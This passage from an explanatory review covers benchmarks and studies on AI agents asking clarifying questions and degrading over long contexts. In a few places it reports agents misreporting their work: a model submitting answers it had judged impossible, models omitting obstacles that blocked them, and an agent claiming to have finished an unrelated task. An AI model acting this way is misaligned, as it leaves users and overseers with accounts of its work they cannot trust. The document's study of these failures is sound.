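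In AM-BENCH, by contrast, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and this held for goals, inputs and constraints. Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. AM-BENCH removes a whole category of information, and its ambiguous versions keep useful hints, such as the ban on clearly secret material. LHAW removes only one or two details, and a vague phrase like "the file" gives the agent hardly more information than leaving the detail out. Vague phrases help when they narrow the options but do harm when they only make the request look complete.

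AM-BENCH's result for missing constraints also has a simpler cause: it scored agents against rules they had never seen. LHAW's comparison covers only one agent and one set of tasks, and its explanation is a conjecture. Testing that explanation would require counting how often agents notice the same gap under each wording. There is no good reason yet to think that either kind of gap is worse in general.

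### Gaps that appear during the work

In LHAW, information is missing from the request from the start, although the agent may not notice until later. HiL-Bench, from April 2026, focuses on gaps that the agent can see only after it has started work. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. People edited each task to contain three to five blockers, 1,131 in total.

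Of these blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining "quick". Another asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. Every blocker must have a single correct answer that the agent can't guess or find in its environment. A missing port number doesn't qualify if an experienced developer would assume 8080.

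The agent can ask a simulated person questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant. According to the benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about information it cannot find. A low score therefore can't be explained by the agent not knowing it could ask.

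To check that the blockers emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without its tools for inspecting the data. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because the request itself often contains both conflicting statements.

In the paper's main result, models reached 75–89% pass@3 when they had all the information and 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. Averaging the two halves of the paper's main table gives 77–87% for the first range and leaves the second unchanged.

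| Model | Database tasks, all information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

This collapse is partly arithmetic, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, it will resolve all four in 14% of runs, and at least one of three runs will succeed 36% of the time. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks and passed 39% of those tasks, about as expected for an agent that misses two blockers in five. The test was designed to penalize such misses severely, and few everyday requests are likely to contain four blockers that nobody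 could guess, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use.

#### Counting the questions as well

An agent could find most blockers by asking about everything, so HiL-Bench has a second measure, Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

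Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which is too high for an agent whose other 46 questions were useless.

This formula reflects a judgement about how to weigh unnecessary questions against missed blockers. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four blockers has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions. Neither agent can pass the task. A user who has plenty of time and wants to avoid a serious mistake might well prefer the agent that asked 50 questions, because it found four of the blockers.

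The two components help show how models differ. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, and 55% of its questions were relevant, but it resolved only 14% of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and resolved 59% of the blockers, though only 36% of its questions were relevant. On the software tasks, none of the four models resolved more than 37% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues think that models know so many common programming solutions that they adopt one without checking whether it fits. There is no common solution for a business's private definition of "overcrowded", so the missing information is easier to notice.

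Noticing a gap does not always prevent a failure. The researchers used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of mistake. The GPT models failed mostly by acting on false beliefs, and having someone to ask changed this very little. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, or that the task was impossible, and submitted an answer anyway. In one category, this accounted for 9 of its 20 failures when it had nobody to ask and 8 of 20 when it had the question tool, though these are small samples.

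### How late-2026 models score

The best models are now much better at this test. Scale Labs ranks models by an unlabeled percentage that is almost certainly pass@3. Most of the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.3% matches the pass@3 of 4% that the paper reports for it, not the Ask-F1 of 28%.

| Model | Paper, pass@3 | Current ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
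| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 4.3% |

Several older models score 10 to 15 points higher in the ranking than in the paper, probably because something about the testing has changed. Comparing models within the ranking is therefore safer. The leader there scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6, but the margins of error are around 4 to 6 points, so the top three are practically indistinguishable. Newer models don't always do better, and Gemini 4 Carbon is well behind its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

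Even the top-ranked model failed all three attempts at about a fifth of the tasks. It may have struggled more with finding the blockers than with writing code. Scale Labs lists three models above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks. However, the two sets of tasks differ. The HiL-Bench ranking also has no scores for the newest models with all the information supplied, which would show how many failures come from writing code.

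The scores also don't show whether these models have learned to ask well or just to ask a lot, because pass@3 doesn't count unnecessary questions. And 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations. The scores are good evidence that agents' performance no longer has to drop sharply when a task requires questions, but weaker evidence that an agent will ask an actual user the right question about a new kind of work.

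### When the answer arrives

A correct answer may come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of LHAW's requests in more than 6,000 runs. They switched off the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, so the results did not depend on whether the agent noticed the gap. The information came at a chosen point, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. For each model and task, they set that point as a percentage of the average number of actions the model needed with complete instructions.

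Their explanation starts from commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the commitment by then, they propose that

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time without a piece of information and 80% of the time when it has that information from the start. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the information, getting it now can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. A missing goal should affect almost every action from the beginning, while a missing data source matters only once the agent needs the data.

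The results below are pass@3, averaged over models and requests.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Software, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Software, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
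| Software, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, early answers about the goal helped far more than later ones. But these runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer at the 10% mark comes at the first or second action, which is nearly the same as having it before starting. The comparison also rests on only 18 pairs of model and request.

On the software tasks, every late answer was better than none, and an answer about the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any answer supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done, but an agent can often revert an edit to code. On TheAgentCompany, success was so low even with complete requests (20% for goals) that the timing of answers about the goal made no reliable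 difference. Across the whole experiment, answers had a statistically significant benefit only for outcome-critical requests, and only when they came by the 30% mark. Early answers are generally better, but the study doesn't establish a point after which asking is useless.

On their own, the models asked for missing information late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates for the same three models on the same benchmark (87%, 79% and 32%, respectively). The two tests differed in task selection and setup, so a model's rate of asking in one test doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

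These results are in some tension with HiL-Bench. An answer helps most before the agent has committed to an approach, but Opus 4.6 could identify few of the blockers before looking at the data. An agent can get around this by reading the data before it changes anything. With the expense report, it could open all the receipts, find the private weekend and the missing period, and ask about both before filling in any cells.

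### Training agents to ask

Deng and colleagues trained a small separate model, which they call a clarifier, to ask questions on the agent's behalf. After each tool call, it reads the conversation and the tool's result and either asks the user something or stays silent. The researchers know the user's true goal during training, so they can measure how much an answer helps. They reward the clarifier by

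reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

Here P is the probability the clarifier assigns to the text of the true goal, and L is the length of that text in tokens. The reward is positive if the question and answer make the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier stays silent. A pointless question can lower the probability, which makes the reward negative. The average reward reached about 0.15 during training, which means a typical exchange made each token of the goal roughly 16% more probable.

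For this to work, the simulated user had to withhold the goal when asked a vague question. Otherwise, the clarifier could earn a high reward without learning what to ask.

The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test, and tested it with five agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. With a larger clarifier that lacked this training, the agents' average success fell slightly, to 23.0%, with 2.6 questions per task. The trained clarifier's gain was 1.4 points on the 115 retail tasks and 5.4 points on the 50 airline tasks. Counting every task equally, instead of averaging the two groups, gives a gain of 2.6 points.

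That improvement is modest, but even complete information would have helped little. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success was 15.4% without questions, 17.8% with the clarifier and 18% when the agent had the user's full intent from the start. Most failures had causes that clarifying questions could not fix. Deng and colleagues also varied how many questions the clarifier could ask. Success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra exchanges filled the context with distracting text.

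Trinh and colleagues instead trained the agent itself, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On tasks it hadn't seen, the trained model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and passed more often. Training on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, although the improvement was smaller. This suggests that the model learned something general about spotting gaps, but the researchers tested it on only 30 tasks of each kind.

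These rewards, like Ask-F1, determine how likely a question must be to hit a blocker before it is worth asking. In a task with four blockers, a hit earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a miss loses 0.1. The model therefore gains on average from any question with more than about a 15% chance of hitting a blocker. That threshold may be reasonable for a software company but infuriating for a busy executive. Every task in the benchmark contains several blockers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the trained model would ask needless questions when a request is already complete.

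### Obstacles that agents don't mention

An agent that neither finds missing information nor asks for it can still report what is missing when it finishes. For example, if an agent adding up expenses can't open one of the receipts, it can say so in its final message. The user can then add the amount by hand instead of relying on a total that is too low. This disrupts the user less than a question partway through the task.

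OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who run the models in a different harness may have to add similar instructions themselves.

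## Why models use a long text less well than a short one

An agent that asks the right question may need the answer fifty steps later, when it may be one line among 100,000 tokens of emails, file listings and error messages. Even if the text fits easily in the context window, the model can overlook the line, or find it and draw the wrong conclusion.

### How a model draws on its context

Most current language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key works like a label, and the value holds the information to pass on. To process a token, the model compares its query with the key of each token so far, which gives a score s for each one. It then converts the scores into weights and adds up the values in proportion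 to them:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The attention weights always add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and the rest have a score of 0. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets 96% of the weight. Among 100,000 it gets 18%, and among a million it gets 2%.

A model can avoid this dilution by learning to give relevant tokens higher scores. In the example, a score of 14.6 would restore the 96% among 100,000 tokens. Real models also run many of these calculations in parallel in each of dozens of layers, so the example illustrates a tendency but doesn't predict a model's accuracy.

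Attention also has to account for word order. Many models do this by making the score depend partly on the distance between two tokens, which matters for some of the experiments below.

### Similar passages

The mailbox in the expense-report example may contain last year's expense policy as well as the current one. Both mention hotels, limits and receipts, so both are likely to score highly when the agent looks for the hotel limit. Researchers call misleading material like the old policy a distractor. In the numerical example, one distractor token with a score of 9 would receive as much weight as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens.

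There is good experimental evidence that distractors cause errors. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents short tool-use tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other material, and in one case 800,000. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, performed worst when the padding was descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens hurt its performance less, and coherent text from novels or Wikipedia hurt it least. However, this comparison used harmful tasks, so the scores reflect refusals as well as mistakes.

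Even text that doesn't resemble the answer can interfere. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked models to add up three variables from a list of 50. When about 7,000 tokens of essays separated the list from the question, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 96% to 37%. The drop was smaller, 48 points, even with 30,000 tokens of blank spaces in place of the essays.

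Coding agents produce their own distractors. As Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *CORVUS*, the usual record of a run keeps old copies of files the agent has since edited, and an outdated copy can look almost identical to the current one.

### Position

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, varied where the passage containing the answer appeared among other passages. Models used it best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Laban and colleagues later saw something similar in conversations, where models gave too little weight to the middle messages.

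Distance from the task also matters. In the experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and xAI's Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the padding came before the task description than when it came after. With the padding first, the description came right before the agent started work. In an ordinary run, the request comes first and the tool results pile up after it, which is closer to the worse arrangement.

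These findings are solid evidence that where information appeared in a text affected how well models from 2023 to 2025 used it. Position doesn't explain the whole decline, because models also got worse on longer texts when the information was in the best position available.

### Length alone

A long text usually contains more distractors and makes a given fact harder to find. To measure the effect of length itself, Du and colleagues took short problems that models could usually solve and put filler between the evidence and the question. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than without the filler.

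In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

The researchers next masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This matched the short version, except that the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions further apart.

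| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, since the masked tokens received no weight, but the distance between the evidence and the question could. In another test, Du and colleagues kept that distance from growing by placing the evidence next to the question and putting 30,000 spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But the models could attend to the spaces, so dilution may explain this drop. Neither test removes both distance and dilution, so the effect of "length alone" may be a combination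 of the two.

The recitation test also proves a little less than the paper's title suggests, because a model that can recite the evidence when asked may not have attended to it properly while solving the problem.

Larger models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude had the largest drop, from 82% to 15% on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of Claude's responses probably contained no usable answer. Claude's reported scores for adding variables match its scores for writing code at every length, probably because of a copying error in the paper.

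If length itself does harm, shortening the text should help. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that copy alone. This raised its score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the text included 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. It also raised the score by about 6 points with no filler, so a small part of the gain may come from restating the problem. The method depends on the model copying the right passage, which is much harder when nobody has marked where the evidence is.

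### Scarce training on long inputs

A model learns to handle distances between tokens from its training texts. If few of those texts require it to connect two facts 100,000 tokens apart, it gets little practice at this. This would explain why masked filler does harm, since it puts familiar tokens at an unfamiliar distance from each other. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier research that attributes the problem to a bias, acquired in training, towards certain positions. Hadeliya and colleagues also suggest that training may focus on short sequences.

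Both papers infer this cause from the decline, without retraining a model to test it. *StateBench*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, provides more direct evidence. It tests how well models track information that changes throughout a long document, at four levels of difficulty. Ai2 reports that targeted training helps recurrent and hybrid models handle longer sequences. Recurrent models carry a running memory through the text instead of using attention, which compares every token with all the earlier ones. Hybrid models combine the two methods. The result shows that training can reduce the problem, but the benefit may not carry over fully to models that rely on attention alone.

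### From one planted sentence to "context rot"

In the best-known early test of long inputs, a model must find one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long, unrelated text, the haystack. Greg Kamradt's 2023 version used essays by Paul Graham and varied the length of the text and the position of the needle. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that some early long-context models failed even this relatively simple task.

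However, finding one sentence is a small part of most work. RULER, released in 2024, kept the adjustable length but varied the task. Its 13 tasks cover retrieval, following a chain of references, combining information from across the text, and answering questions. Length affected scores on some tasks much more than on others. In tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-4o's score on one set of RULER questions fell only from 90% at 4,000 tokens to 88% at 128,000. On a harder set, it fell from 71% to 63%.

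The needle test is also weak because its questions often repeat words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. NoLiMa (2025) removed this overlap. For example, the text might include "Ana lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question might be "Who lives in Paris?" The model then has to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris before it can find the sentence. Zheng and colleagues take NoLiMa's results as a sign that models work well only on texts much shorter than the longest they accept.

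Also in 2025, Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI systems, published a report that popularized the term "context rot". Its researchers kept the task simple while lengthening the input, and found that accuracy fell across a range of models that were current at the time. They supplied the whole text in a single prompt, whereas an agent's own actions help fill its context.

### Which tests are still hard

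MRCR is a harder version of the needle test. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as repeated requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The other replies are distractors, so the model must track order as well as content.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, with eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The strongest models have therefore largely solved this test. Finding a single planted sentence should be even easier, although OpenAI's announcement includes no scores for RULER or NoLiMa.

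Progress on MRCR has not been steady. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9%, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a newsletter review of the model. The drop shows that a newer model can lose an ability that an older one had. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at ordinary long documents, because few of them contain eight almost identical passages.

GraphWalks requires more reasoning. The tester fills the context with a list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names. In the "parents" task, the model must list every node that links to a given node, which amounts to searching the text for one name. In the breadth-first search task, it must find all the nodes a certain number of links away from a starting node. This requires a new search for each node it found in the previous round, so missing one link can make it miss every node beyond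 that link.

Anthropic published these scores in June 2026 in the Claude Mythos 5 system card, the technical report that accompanied the model's release. They are F1 scores, which fall when a model omits correct nodes or includes wrong ones.

| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
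| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 45.4% |

At 256,000 tokens, the Claude models' scores on the parents task no longer differ enough to tell the models apart. Their scores on breadth-first search still do, and every model in the table scores at least 11 points lower on the longer version of that task than on the shorter one. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain because its scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the search instructions for its own models.

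Starting with the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's long-context section has consisted of a single test, ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that reproduces the program's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic values the test because its runs cover all lengths up to a million tokens and resemble practical work.

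ProgramBench is more realistic than a test that uses a list of meaningless names, but it can't show how much of a failure is due to length. An agent may fall short because it lost track of something it read earlier or because it couldn't work out how the program behaves. ProgramBench measures several abilities together, as do LOCA-bench and other tests in which the agent gathers its own context. GraphWalks and MRCR are less like real work but better at isolating the effect of a long text.

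### The advertised window and the working length

The size of the context window doesn't show how much text a model can use well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a 2026 description of the model, gives an average score of 91.8% on the company's eight-request version of MRCR for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a score of 54.0% at a million tokens. A developer could fill the window without getting an error message and still get the wrong passage almost half the time on this kind of task.

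The gap was even wider for some agents in 2025. Grok 4 Fast had an advertised window of 2 million tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues found that its score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of random padding and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano had a window of 1 million tokens, and its score fell from about 80% to 40% at 200,000. These were the easiest tasks in the benchmark, with step-by-step instructions, so the agents didn't need to plan much. The padding was meaningless and came after the task, which made the test harder than working with most real documents.

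How long a text a model can handle depends on the task and on how many errors the user can tolerate. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on finding a node's parents in a graph and 79.4% on breadth-first search. A user could reasonably give such a model an entire long contract to find one clause, but would have more reason to split up the work or check the result when tracing every consequence of changing that clause through several layers of cross-references.

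## How agents decline as their own record grows

An agent's context is mostly a record of its own actions and their results, so the agent must decide what to read as well as find information in a long text. If a mailbox search returns 50 messages at a time and the agent preparing the expense report looks only at the first 50, a receipt in the fifty-first message never enters its context, however well the model handles long inputs. The agent must also keep following instructions from the start of the run, such as not to send the report, after dozens of tool results. And it must handle facts that can change during the run, such as when a corrected hotel bill arrives and the record contains both versions.

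When a coding agent edits a file, any copy of that file already in its record becomes out of date. Zheng and colleagues found that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads on one set of programming tasks (834 of 3,207) were of files it had already opened. Some of these were probably sensible checks after an edit, but each added another full copy of the file to the record. In one run, the agent changed a file and then tried to replace a passage from the old version. The edit failed because the passage no longer existed.

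CORVUS keeps only the current copy of each file in the context and refreshes it before every step. Across four models, it reduced input tokens by 9–50% but changed success rates by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Stale copies therefore seem to make coding agents slower and more expensive more than they make them fail, perhaps because a failed edit produces an error message, whereas using an outdated hotel bill would not.

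### The same tasks in larger surroundings

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how agents perform when the request stays the same but the amount of data in their environment grows. It adapts 15 tasks from an existing agent benchmark, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, or finding low-stock products in an online shop. A program generates as many courses, emails, products or table rows as the tester wants, including irrelevant ones. Local imitations replace services such as Google Calendar and the course site Canvas, so nothing changes between runs. At the end, a script compares the resulting files or records with the correct ones, and the agent passes or fails.

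The researchers measured the size of the surroundings with a script that fetched everything an agent would need to read and counted the tokens. They used seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and five random versions of each task at each size, for 75 samples per size and 525 in total. The table gives success rates for five of the sizes.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
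|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
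| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Overflow explains part of the fall. When the record outgrew a model's window, the harness kept the most recent tokens and dropped the oldest, so the user's request would be lost first if nothing protected it. At the largest size, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 1.84 million tokens, about nine times its window. It fetched six times as much tool output as the environment contained, presumably because it kept going back for material the harness had cut. Its 14.7% success rate at that size is therefore largely due to truncation. But its success rate had already dropped to 65.3% at 64,000 tokens, where the average run came to 114,000 tokens and still fitted in the window.

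GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash seem to have declined because they read too little. Overflow can't explain much of their decline, since their runs at the largest size averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, well within their context windows. At that size, GPT-5.2 fetched an average of about 125,000 tokens of tool output when there were 256,000 to read. At the smallest size, it fetched 10,500 when there were 8,000. An agent can sometimes skip material safely, for instance by having a database filter the rows, but Zeng and colleagues found that models that fetched more tended to succeed more often.

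Performance also declines because the same request requires more work as its surroundings grow, a cause that has little to do with how models handle text. A timetable for 100 courses needs more correct entries than one for 10, and a single wrong entry can fail the task.

Zeng and colleagues also read through the runs and described four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments. One was insufficient exploration. In the clearest example, an agent had to list every product in a shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent fetched only the first 100. None of them qualified, so it concluded that no product did and left the file empty. It failed because it never requested the rest of the catalogue, not because it overlooked something in a long text.

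Another agent failed to combine its sources when it built an exam timetable from the course announcements and ignored the exams that teachers had announced by email. An agent also showed weaker instruction following when it was asked to keep the column names of an existing file and wrote "A_conversion_pct" instead of "A_conversion %". Zeng and colleagues explain that the agent never inspected the file, but the run they print includes a call to read it, so the agent may have seen the right names and lost them later. In the remaining kind of failure, an agent copies information incorrectly. A database query returned a machine's vibration reading as 1.61, but the agent typed 2.46 into its code and reported a fault when the reading was normal. The paper doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so these examples can't show which one matters most.

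Newer models do much better. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at the two largest sizes in August 2026, using a harness that periodically summarised the record. It succeeded on 86.7% of tasks at 128,000 tokens and 65.3% at 256,000, so it still lost a quarter of its successes when the surroundings doubled in size. They also cite a score of 49.3% at the largest size for MiniMax M3 in a plain harness, compared with 5.3% for the earlier M2.1.

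### Dense tool output and changing clues

A record's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to use. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares records of the same length that spread their information differently. Each record is the log of a game in which a player tries to guess a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the player learns which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. A program generated the logs, which are 32,000 to 4 million tokens long, and the models answered questions about them. Because the models didn't choose what to read, the benchmark tests how well they use an agent's record rather than build one.

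In one format, the search tool returns only the candidates that fit every condition, and the log has hundreds of short rounds. In the other, it returns a full list for each condition, so the log has fewer rounds, with large blocks of data. Fang and colleagues also calculated how many tokens a model must go through to collect the evidence for a question. These are GPT-4.1's results on logs of 128,000 tokens.

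| Format of the log | Question about | Tokens needed for the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Many short rounds | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short rounds | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few long rounds | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Few long rounds | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy fell as questions required more evidence, even though the logs were equally long. Large blocks of tool output reduced accuracy a lot when they contained the answer, but only a little when the question concerned something else, since the model could skip over them. However, some questions about tool output also require exact positions in a list, where a small slip makes the answer wrong. The four averages can't separate the effect of such differences between questions from the effect of the amount of evidence.

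The hardest question required the model to combine all the clues and name the hidden Pokémon. GPT-4.1 answered correctly in roughly 30–40% of the shorter logs. When the researchers replaced every name and attribute with a meaningless code, nearly all models' scores dropped to almost zero. With real names, a model can fill gaps from what it already knows about Pokémon, so its score partly reflects that knowledge. An agent working with a company's private order numbers has no such knowledge to draw on. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. Grok 4.1 averaged above 50% at 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30% at 1 million.

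### Going back to an earlier job

A user may also return to something the agent did days earlier, with a request like "Buy that movie we saved earlier." *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) imitated this with 56 tasks on live websites, each split into two parts. After the agent finished the first part, the researchers added records of unrelated tasks until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They then gave the agent the second part, whose wording relied on a detail from the first, such as finding restaurants near "that airport" after an earlier search for hotels.

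With no unrelated tasks in between, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of runs and OpenAI's o4-mini in 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 2.7% and o4-mini's to 21.2%. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 40–50% to less than 10%, which fits GPT-4.1 but not o4-mini. Chung and colleagues suggest that o4-mini declined less because it is a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem before it answers.

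Agents mostly failed by losing track of the job. Many never returned to the right website and carried on with the latest unrelated task. In the worst case, an agent reported that it had completed the unrelated task. Others repeated an action that didn't work until they ran out of steps, which happened in 44% of GPT-4.1's runs across all lengths. Agents had instructions to recognise such loops and try something else, but these rarely helped.

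Length is only part of the explanation here, too. The agent began the second part on a web page from the last unrelated task, so it first had to detect that it was in the wrong place. Success dropped sharply as soon as the researchers added any unrelated history. The result is stronger evidence of how easily recent work can distract an agent than of the effect of each additional token.

### Keeping the record short

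Developers have several ways to reduce what the model has to read at each step:

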